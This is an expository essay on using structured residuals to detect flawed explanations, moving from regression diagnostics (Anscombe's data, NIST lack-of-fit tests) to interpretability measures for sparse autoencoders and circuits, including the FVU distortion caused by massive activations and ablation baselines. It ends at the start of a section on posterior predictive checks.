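# Structured residuals as evidence that an explanation of a model is systematically wrong

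## What a residual is, and what explanations of neural networks leave unexplained

A residual is the difference between what happened and what an explanation predicted. Statisticians study the residuals of a fitted equation because they often show that the equation has the wrong form. The same idea applies to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Researchers in this field build explanations that reproduce part of what a network does and miss the rest. What they miss may be a scatter of small, unrelated details, in which case the explanation is only incomplete. It may also be a structured residual, which has a pattern that would not be expected if the explanation were right. The explanation may then be using the wrong sort of parts or lack a whole mechanism, and adding more parts of the same sort will not fix those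 problems.

### Residuals in regression

The simplest setting is regression, where an analyst fits an equation to a set of cases. Each case has an input $x_i$ and an observed value $y_i$, and the equation gives a prediction $\hat y_i$. The residual of a case is $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, which is positive where the prediction was too low and negative where it was too high. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

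The usual one-number summary of the fit is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean of the observed values, so the denominator is the squared error from predicting the mean for every $x$. R-squared is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for an equation that does no better than the mean. *Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), notes that it is negative if the equation fits worse than a horizontal line. Interpretability papers more often report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of what is being reconstructed. FVU equals $1 - R^2$ for a single number, but for a vector the numerator and denominator are each summed over all the coordinates, so the coordinates with the largest variance dominate.

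In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets that show how little such a summary pins down. Each has eleven points. The mean of $x$ is 9 in all four and the mean of $y$ is 7.50, and the variances agree as well. In its course example on these data, Duke University's *Anscombe Regression Example*, the university's statistics department fits a line to each set and gets the same line every time, $y = 3.00 + 0.50x$, with an R-squared of 0.67 and a residual standard error (roughly, the size of a typical miss) of 1.24. Sets I, II and III share their $x$ values, so their residuals from the common line can stand side by side:

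| x | Set I | Set II | Set III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −0.74 | −1.90 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.18 | −0.76 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 7 | −1.68 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| 8 | −0.05 | 1.14 | −0.23 |
| 9 | 1.31 | 1.27 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.14 | −0.54 |
| 11 | −0.17 | 0.76 | −0.69 |
| 12 | 1.84 | 0.13 | −0.85 |
| 13 | −1.92 | −0.76 | 3.24 |
| 14 | −0.04 | −1.90 | −1.16 |

Set I shows a good fit. The residuals switch sign back and forth, and knowing $x$ barely helps predict them. In set II the residuals rise from −1.90 to 1.27 and fall back to −1.90, almost symmetrically. Those data lie on a smooth curve with hardly any scatter, so a quadratic equation would reduce the residuals to nearly zero. The line leaves a third of the variance unexplained mainly because it misses the curve, and collecting more points from the same curve would not shrink that share.

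Set III has one outlier, at $x = 13$. The other ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope near 0.35, but the outlier tilts the fitted line away from them, so their residuals fall steadily from 0.39 to −1.16 as $x$ increases. An analyst who saw only those ten residuals might look for a missing trend, when the actual fault is that one point has too much influence on the fit.

In set IV, ten points share $x = 8$ and the eleventh is at $x = 19$, $y = 12.50$. The fitted line passes through the average of the ten and through the eleventh point, whose residual is therefore zero whatever its $y$ value. If that point were at $y = 7$, the slope would be 0 instead of 0.50. The claim that $y$ rises with $x$ thus depends on one observation, even though that observation has the smallest residual in the set. Detecting this dependence requires a different check, such as deleting the point and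 refitting, which here leaves no slope to estimate.

Textbook diagnostics are built around patterns like these. A curve in the residuals suggests that the equation has the wrong shape. The engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*. The residuals from a quadratic, a sensible first guess for a set of thermocouple readings, rise and fall in cycles over a range about fifty times as wide as the range left by a flexible smoothing method. Residuals that spread out as the prediction grows suggest that the noise scales with the quantity being measured, or that effects the equation adds together actually multiply.

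Correlation between the residuals of neighbouring cases suggests that something carries over from one case to the next. Analysts check for this by plotting each residual against its successor (the lag plot in NIST's *How can I assess whether the random errors are independent*) or by plotting all the residuals in the order the data were collected. Penn State's *Residuals vs. Order Plot* notes that the order must be known. NIST added a drift of 0.3 units per measurement to a pressure experiment, and the trend is plain in the residuals but invisible in a plot of the raw data, where the main effect obscures it.

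Residuals can also depend on a variable that the equation leaves out, even when they show no pattern against the variables it includes. NIST advises plotting them against every available variable, including ones that nobody expects to matter, such as the temperature of the laboratory or the day of the measurement.

A clean plot may also be an artefact of the fitting. Least squares forces the residuals to have zero correlation with every input in the equation, so a plot against one of those inputs can never show a straight-line trend, whatever the true relationship is. NIST's *Case Study — Pontius Data* notes that such plots are good at revealing a missing squared term but poor at revealing a missing logarithm or reciprocal, because the pattern left by those terms would have to correlate strongly with the input on the horizontal axis, which the fit rules out.

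### Explanations of a network, and what each leaves over

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this running vector as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that layer. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the values inside the network on a given input its activations.

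The standard name for this running vector is the residual stream. The name comes from an older network design in which each layer supplies only a correction to its input, and the designers called that correction a residual. The residual stream is part of the network itself, but it can be confused with a residual in the statistical sense, which exists only once there is an explanation to subtract.

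Individual coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis is superposition: the network represents more features (properties such as "this text is in French") than the vector has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions from activations alone. In their survey of the subject, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as two steps:

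$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector and $z$ is a much longer list of coefficients, most of which are zero because the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ small, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of nonzero coefficients low. The result explains the activation vector on each input as a sum of a few features in specific amounts. The residual of this explanation is the vector $e(h) = h - \hat h$, also called the reconstruction error or dark matter.

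As with least squares, an SAE trained to its optimum has a residual that averages zero over the training data. This happens because training adjusts $c$, so the zero average is not evidence for the features.

A transcoder has the same two-step form as an SAE, but it describes a step of the network's computation rather than a state. It reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its residual is the MLP's real output minus the predicted one. Researchers can swap a network's MLPs for transcoders to get a replacement model, then draw a graph of which features influenced which on a particular prompt. They usually add error nodes, which contain the transcoders' residuals at each position and layer. These nodes make the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

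A circuit explanation is a claim that a small subset of a network's parts carries out a given behaviour. Researchers cannot settle this by observation alone, so they intervene on the network. In ablation, they replace an internal value with a neutral one, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and see what changes. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The neuron detected French well in both networks, but the larger one hardly depended on it.

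In patching, the substitute value comes from running the model on another input. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", a competent model continues with "Mary". A researcher can run the sentence again with the names swapped, copy one internal vector from that run into the original run, and check whether the answer changes to "John". If it does, that vector carried information about who was giving the bag and who was receiving it.

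To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well it does the task alone. The residual is the gap between the full network's output and the circuit's. For the task of making verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a small research model, Shi and colleagues report that circuits of roughly 100 SAE features account for a majority of the behaviour, while circuits of ordinary neurons need about 1,500 to account for half. An SAE's residual is a vector for every token, but a circuit's is usually a single score averaged over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

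Published explanations of every kind leave a lot unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which means an FVU of at most 0.35. When researchers replaced an 18-layer model with transcoders, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes. The team that graphed these paths of influence for Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. These percentages can't be converted into one another because they have different denominators (variance, paths through a graph and prompts).

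### Pure error and lack of fit

How much of a residual could a better explanation remove? Regression has an exact answer when some inputs occur more than once. Write $y_{ij}$ for the $j$-th observation at input $x_i$, $n_i$ for the number of observations there, and $\bar y_i$ for their average. The sum of squared residuals then splits in two:

$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\hat y_i)^2 = \sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2 + \sum_i n_i(\bar y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

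The first sum on the right is the pure error. A function of $x$ gives the same prediction for every observation at the same $x$, so no such function can remove the scatter of those observations around their average. The second sum, the lack of fit, measures how far the predictions are from those averages, and a better function could reduce it to zero.

NIST demonstrates this split with data from a load cell, which measures force by how far it bends. Around 1975 the NIST scientist Paul Pontius recorded the cell's deflection at 20 loads, twice at each. A straight line fits the data so well that the software prints R-squared as 100.0%. The residual sum of squares is 0.00017915, about one part in 87,000 of the total of 15.604. But the two readings at each load agree with each other far better than they agree with the line. Pure error accounts for 0.00000092 of the residual sum, and lack of fit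 accounts for the other 0.00017823, more than 99%. Plotted against load, the residuals form a clear arch. Adding a squared term reduces the average size of the residuals from 0.00183 to 0.00016, an improvement that calibration specialists consider important.

So a residual can be tiny and still come almost entirely from error in the equation. Whether this matters depends on the use. NIST notes that an equation explaining just over half of the variation in stock prices would make its owner a good deal of money, while explaining virtually all of the variation may not be enough for calibrating an instrument.

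In the lack-of-fit test, described in NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, the analyst divides each of the two sums by its degrees of freedom and takes the ratio of lack of fit to pure error. If the equation is right, both quantities estimate the same noise variance and the ratio should be near 1. For the load cell it is about 215. The test requires repeated inputs, because without them there is no separate estimate of the noise. Anscombe's sets I, II and III never repeat an $x$, so the analyst cannot split their residuals this way. Set IV repeats $x = 8$ ten times but has only one other input. A straight line can always pass through the averages at two inputs, so the lack of fit is zero however poorly the line describes the data.

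The division between pure error and lack of fit also depends on which variables are treated as inputs. Pontius's second reading was higher than his first in 13 of the 20 pairs, and a t-test of the differences gives a p-value of 0.031. If load is the only input, that difference is part of pure error, but if reading order is also an input, some of it becomes lack of fit.

A neural network's activations and output probabilities are a fixed function of its input. Chat products give varying answers mainly because the software around the network draws each token at random from those probabilities. Without sampling, the same text produces the same numbers every time, so pure error is zero and the whole residual of any explanation is lack of fit. The network itself is a function of the input that would remove this residual.

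In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines observes that commercial services still give varying outputs when the software always takes the most probable token. The company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. With modified code, the company ran the open model Qwen3-8B deterministically. So the variation comes from the system that runs the network, not from the network itself. A researcher with a private copy can eliminate the variation, or measure it by running the same input repeatedly.

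Something like noise does return when an explanation uses only part of the input. The claim "this feature responds to French" predicts the feature's activation from one property of the text, but two French sentences can activate it quite differently. As with Pontius's second readings, this scatter looks like pure error, but a richer description of the sentences would account for it.

The classical lack-of-fit test is useless here. Because pure error is zero, any misfit makes the ratio infinite, so every explanation that doesn't reproduce the network exactly fails. A useful test must instead determine whether the misfit has a pattern that matters for the explanation's claims.

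A toy case from the theory of superposition shows what such a pattern can look like. Suppose a network stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Both are zero on most inputs and positive on a few, independently of each other and with equal variance. Setting negative values of $h$ to zero recovers $f_1$ almost perfectly, because the two features are seldom active together. The best linear readout of $f_1$ is $h/2$ plus a constant. It leaves half of the variance of $f_1$ unexplained, which matches the limit that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts of two features in one dimension. An FVU of 0.5 on its own could equally come from a readout of the right form and a noisy signal. But apart from a constant, the residual here is $(f_1+f_2)/2$, which is half the value of the active feature on nearly every input where one is active. More data would not shrink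 this residual, but a researcher who plotted it against the features would see that the readout has the wrong form.

Papers often label the leftover as noise anyway. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, models an activation as a sparse combination of directions plus a term $\varepsilon$, which it describes as noise. This is a harmless modelling convenience, but the network is deterministic, so as a claim about the network, "noise" has to mean something more specific. It could mean that the leftover is the sum of many small features, none of which matters alone, that later layers don't use it, or that it comes from the fitting, since some sparsity penalties shrink the coefficients even of correctly identified directions. These are empirical claims, and any of them could be false for a given SAE. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024)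 found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the SAE error vector, which would be surprising if the error were noise.

A residual can also be deterministic without having a pattern. A pseudorandom number generator is deterministic, yet its output passes ordinary statistical tests for randomness. In principle, a network's residual could likewise be fixed by the input but have no regularity that bears on the explanation. Someone who calls the remaining error "only noise" is claiming roughly this, and needs to argue for it.

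## Choosing the measure in which the residual is taken

Before looking for a pattern in a residual, a researcher has to choose where to measure it. For an SAE, the natural place is the activation vector $h$, where the residual is $h - \hat h$ and FVU gives its relative size. The researcher can also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the network, run the later layers, and compare next-token probabilities, the loss on real text, or the score on a task. These measures weight the same error differently. An error along a direction that later layers don't use raises FVU but leaves the loss unchanged, while a tiny error along a direction they amplify can make the predictions much worse.

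The amount of variance in a direction can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a site where the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token position. An SAE trained on the activations there used 593 features to reconstruct that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. They also describe an experiment on concept vectors (a model's activation when asked about one concept, minus the average for a hundred others), in which one component held only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance. Replacing that component with the matching one from another concept's vector put the other concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything except that component was replaced. This experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication.

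Researchers use the name "dark matter" for residuals measured in several different ways. The survey by Shi and colleagues sets the three figures given earlier beside a formula for Gemma 2 9B:

| Explanation | Unexplained | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% | activation variance |
| SAEs with $n$ features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B | $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ | activation variance |
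| Transcoders for an 18-layer model | 39% | paths from input to output, weighted by strength |
| Graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three quarters | prompts tried, by the researchers' own judgement |

The Gemma formula is a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different sizes. It gives an FVU of 0.31 at 16,384 features and 0.22 at a million, with a lower limit of 0.186 that is extrapolated beyond the sizes they measured. Even the top two rows, which nominally share a denominator, are hard to compare because variance can be spread over directions very differently in two networks.

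### When one direction holds most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how uneven that spread is. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten open language models and computed the first principal component (PC1) of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, a known oddity of transformers in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLPs write these values, which draw the attention of later layers to those positions.

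The effect on FVU follows from Pythagoras. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $v_1$ the unit vector along PC1. Split the SAE's residual $e$ into its part along $v_1$ and the part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. The squared lengths add up, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \mathbb{E}(v_1^\top e)^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2$$

The variance splits in the same way. Write $V$ for the total variance, $\mathbb{E}\|h-\mu\|^2$, and $w_1$ for PC1's share of it, so that $w_1V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside. Delisle and Tan call the outside part the content variance. Dividing the equation by $V$, and multiplying and dividing each term by its own share, gives

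$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The usual figure therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor that depends on the network's activations and hardly at all on the quality of the SAE. The measured ratios matched the formula to within 0.2%. These are the results for five of the models, on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text that the SAEs had not seen:

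| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. Their total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the lowest in the table, but their FVU outside PC1 is the highest. Although Gemma's total FVU is 180 times Qwen's, its SAEs reconstruct the content better.

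A nearly empty dictionary for Qwen, one that reproduced PC1 perfectly and predicted the average for everything else, would have a total FVU of $1 - w_1$, or 0.0011. It would explain 99.89% of the variance with one direction, compared with 99.96% for the real SAE, which has thousands of features.

PC1 still matters to the models' predictions, though. When Delisle and Tan fixed Qwen's coefficient along PC1 at its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, which destroys the model's predictions. In GPT-2 the same edit raised the loss by 0.80, but fixing the coefficient at its average for each token position raised it by only 0.004. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on the large values, but those values carry almost no information beyond the token's position. A measure that gives 97% of its weight to reproducing them is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the features that distinguish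 one text from another.

### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call bypass, which removes PC1 from the activations before they reach the SAE. They subtract the mean from each activation to get $x$, subtract the projection of $x$ onto PC1, $(v_1^\top x)v_1$, and train the SAE to reconstruct the rest. They then add the projection and the mean back to the SAE's output before passing it to the network. The network still receives its massive activations, but the SAE no longer has to build them out of features.

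With the same limit of 64 active features per token, bypass lowered the error outside PC1 in every model tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the others. Inserting a Qwen SAE raised the loss by 0.115 without bypass and by 0.065 with it. Bypass probably helps by freeing features to represent other directions. At tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1. However, bypass doesn't explain PC1, because it copies one number per token straight from the network. Like an error node's perfect match, the perfect match along PC1 is therefore not evidence for the features.

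PC1 also distorts another common measure, feature importance, which researchers measure as the rise in loss when they ablate the feature. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. We would expect the opposite, because training ought to find important features more reliably.

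The explanation lies in how an SAE can build a single large direction. Take two unit vectors that lean the same way along $v_1$ and in opposite ways along some unrelated direction $u$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v_1 \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

Adding $d_+$ and $d_-$ in equal amounts reproduces $v_1$ exactly, because their $u$ parts cancel. This works for any $u$ at right angles to $v_1$, so different training runs end up with different pairs, all with the same reconstruction error. If one of the two is removed, the $u$ parts no longer cancel, and at $\theta = 80°$ the resulting error is 2.9 times as long as the original signal. Ablating such a feature therefore does great damage, even though neither $d_+$ nor $d_-$ has any meaning in the network. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four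 models, that alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

Adding a penalty on coefficient size, which favours directions aligned with PC1, raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recur across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. Two sets of SAEs with nearly the same FVU can therefore differ greatly in how many of their most important features are reproducible. Bypass also raised the share of recurring features, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

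The extent of the problem in SAEs published by other groups depends on preprocessing. The median ratio of content to total FVU was 1.02 to 1.05 for the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI's dictionaries take normalized activations, and measuring the GPT-2 dictionary in the original units raises its ratio from 1.03 to 10.9. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. However, Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extreme activations from training, and leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowered its ratio at the early and middle layers to about 1.03.

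The total FVU can be misleading, as it was for one of those Qwen Scope SAEs, at layer 18. It was 0.23 on all tokens and 0.33 without the extreme tokens, so including them seemed to improve the fit. But outside PC1, the FVU on all tokens was 20.8, whereas an SAE that always predicted the average would have scored 1.

The choice of tokens and layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share is only 11%.

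### Loss and the baseline it is measured from

Measuring the residual in the network's predictions avoids this dependence on variance. The loss of a language model is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Papers often convert the loss with an SAE inserted into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

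Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when the researcher removes the activation at the same site, for example by replacing it with zeros, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. A score of 1 means the SAE does not increase the loss, and 0 means it is no better than ablation.

Suppose the network's loss is 2, inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and ablation raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then $(13-3)/(13-2) = 10/11$, or 91%, which makes a large defect look small. A loss of 2 means the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and at a loss of 3 this falls to 5%. In the tests by Delisle and Tan, a similar gap separated Pythia-6.9B, with a loss of 2.97, from Pythia-160M, a model 43 times smaller from the same family, with a loss of 3.95.

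The score is high because the baseline is bad. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a network with a loss of 13 does worse than guessing. If a gentler ablation gave a baseline loss of 7, the same SAE would score 80%, and if it gave 4, the SAE would score 50%.

In a similar real case, the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B explained 98.7% of the activation variance, but inserting one raised the loss from 2.97 to 3.20. That is slightly worse than the 3.19 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which has a fifth of the parameters. Against a baseline loss of 13, loss recovered would have been 98%.

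Many researchers now avoid ablating with zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation over a batch instead, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive and exaggerates the damage from ablation. The paper reports the raw rise in loss alongside loss recovered, so a reader can undo the normalization. Both zero ablation and mean ablation are in use, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores based on them are not comparable.

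Loss is also a flawed measure of explanation because it compares the network's predictions with the text, while an explanation should reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes. Delisle and Tan found that fixing the coefficient along the second principal component of Gemma-2-9B at its average lowered the loss from 2.76 to 2.67. The edited network would score above 1 on loss recovered, although it no longer behaves like the original.

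KL divergence compares the two sets of predictions directly. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the network with the SAE inserted gives it $q(t)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the SAE is zero only when the two agree on every token, and it is never negative, so errors at different positions can't cancel. Suppose that at certain positions the network gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, that inserting the SAE reverses these probabilities, and that the text continues with each word half the time. The average loss is the same either way, but the KL divergence is 1.76. If the next tokens followed the network's original probabilities, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. The two measures differ where those probabilities don't match the text, which may be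 the places a safety researcher cares about.

KL divergence gives most weight to tokens to which the network assigns high probability. If an explanation omits a rare behaviour, the average divergence over ordinary text will barely change.

### Faithfulness of a circuit

For circuits, the usual measure is a task score, rescaled in the same way as loss recovered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines

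$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full network, $m(C)$ is the score when everything outside the circuit $C$ has its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every part does. Putting minus the loss in place of $m$ gives back the formula for loss recovered.

In the sentence about Mary and John, $m$ could be the network's raw output score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose the full network scores 4 and the circuit alone scores 3. If replacing everything with averages gives 0, faithfulness is 75%. Some researchers instead fill in values from the run with the names swapped. Replacing everything then makes the network prefer "John" just as strongly, so the baseline is −4 and faithfulness is 7/8, or 88%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which takes its baseline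 from a corrupted run, counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or above. Our example circuit would pass that threshold with the swapped-name baseline and fail it with the average baseline. In practice the circuit's own score would also change, because the values around it are different. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which faithfulness changed substantially with the method of ablation, and therefore tests its own sets of components under three different interventions.

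Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, meaning the circuit performs the task more strongly than the full network. This excess is also a residual, and it suggests that something outside the circuit normally suppresses the behaviour. Averaging across prompts can hide the excess if faithfulness is below 100% on other prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes calculating the ratio for each prompt from dividing one total by another.

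"Faithfulness" has no standard definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word for the KL divergence between the network and the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Under the ratio definition, a score of 0 means the circuit is useless.

### When a worse fit preserves more of the behaviour

The choice of measure matters partly because different measures don't rank explanations in the same order. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for several layers of the same network. Much of what the residual stream holds at one layer carries over from earlier layers, so ordinary SAEs repeatedly learn the same information. To avoid this, they first fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from each chosen layer to the next, then trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. To rebuild a later activation, they applied the map to the earlier reconstruction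 and added the SAE's output.

On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90% of the activation variance and the new ones 78 to 86%, depending on how many features could be active at once. But the new SAEs gave a lower loss at every setting when all four layers were replaced and each SAE received the network's original activations. At 320 active features per layer, their loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the untouched network.

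When each SAE instead received activations that earlier replacements had altered, ordinary SAEs did better at the smallest feature budgets, and the new SAEs did better at 160 and 320 features. On Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs raised loss by 0.74 to 1.09 in this harder setting, roughly half the increase of 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, the new SAEs usually did worse in a test of whether a classifier stops relying on a misleading cue after features tied to that cue are ablated.

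Poduval and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the parts of the activation that later layers use. This may be right, but in the comparison on original activations, some of the method's advantage in loss may come from using more features. Each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, so only the one at the last chosen layer should affect the output. At that layer, the new method draws on the features of all four dictionaries, up to four times as many as the ordinary SAE has.

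Delisle and Tan report a reversal that does not have this problem. Before training an SAE, they whitened Qwen's activations, which means rescaling them so that variance is more equal across directions. Total FVU became 2.4 times as large, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39% and the loss with the SAE inserted fell from 2.50 to 2.46. A researcher using total FVU would have rejected the better SAE. Error outside PC1 is also an imperfect measure, since whitening reduced it slightly in GPT-2 but the loss got worse.

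The choice of measure should therefore depend on what is being claimed. For a claim about what a layer represents, the residual should be the error in activations, with the dominant directions separated out. For a claim that an explanation reproduces the network's behaviour, the measure should be KL divergence on text where that behaviour occurs. For a claim about a circuit, it should be the score for the circuit's task.

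Whichever measure is used, a report of a residual should state it, along with the denominator (including the ablation baseline and the tokens counted) and the share of variance held by the largest directions. For example, on held-out Wikipedia text, the standard Qwen SAEs have a total FVU of 0.00037, but PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance, and FVU outside PC1 is 0.33. Inserting one of these SAEs raises the loss from 2.51 to 2.63.

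## Setting the reference: what the residual would look like if the explanation were right

Adding a squared term to a fitted line removes some of the squared residual even when the true relationship is straight. Suppose it is straight, and the noise is independent, normally distributed and has the same variance at every $x$. With eleven points, as in Anscombe's sets, the residual of the line has nine degrees of freedom. The squared term uses up one of them, so on average it removes a ninth of the squared residual, or 11%, and about one time in twenty it removes more than 40%. The 6% it removes in set I is therefore no sign of a curve. In set II it removes practically all of the residual, which would almost never happen under these assumptions.

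The assumption about the line and its noise is a reference, and a residual is structured only relative to one. Any finite set of residuals has some pattern if an analyst looks for long enough, and the method of analysis can add patterns of its own. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) mentions a published study in which researchers read too much into the gap between groups of genes on a plot, although expression levels did not differ between the groups. The plot came from linear discriminant analysis, which computes the projection that separates the groups most, so it shows some separation even in pure noise.

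### The lineup protocol

The lineup protocol, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, puts the reference in front of the viewer. For a regression, it works like this:

1. The analyst states a null hypothesis, such as "the equation has the right form and the noise is equally large everywhere".
2. The analyst simulates 19 sets of residuals that are consistent with it.
3. The analyst plots the real residuals and the 19 simulated sets in the same way, removes labels that might give a clue, and puts the real plot at a random position among the others.
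4. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.
5. If the viewer picks the real plot, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

When the null hypothesis is true, nothing distinguishes the real plot from the others, so the viewer picks it with probability 1/20, the usual 5% false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues create the reference in step 2. They draw independent normal random numbers, regress them on the same inputs as the real data, and rescale the residuals so that their sum of squares matches that of the real ones. Because both sets of residuals come from the same fitting procedure, both average zero and have no linear trend, so a viewer can't pick out the real plot by a feature that least squares imposes.

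*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read From Data Plots* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) describes two other ways of generating the null plots. One is to fit the null model and simulate new data from it. The other is permutation, which shuffles one variable while holding the other fixed. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each variable and breaks any association between them. It suits the hypothesis that two variables are unrelated, but it is slightly wrong for the residuals of a fitted line, because shuffled residuals can have a linear trend and the original residuals can't.

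Nineteen simulated plots are a small sample of what the null hypothesis allows, and one may look odder than the real plot by chance. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using many viewers, each with a different set of simulated plots. The analyst then cannot simply multiply chances of 1/20, because viewers may favour the same plot by luck. To allow for this, Li and colleagues collected 720 evaluations of 36 lineups in which every plot was simulated.

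### Posterior predictive checks

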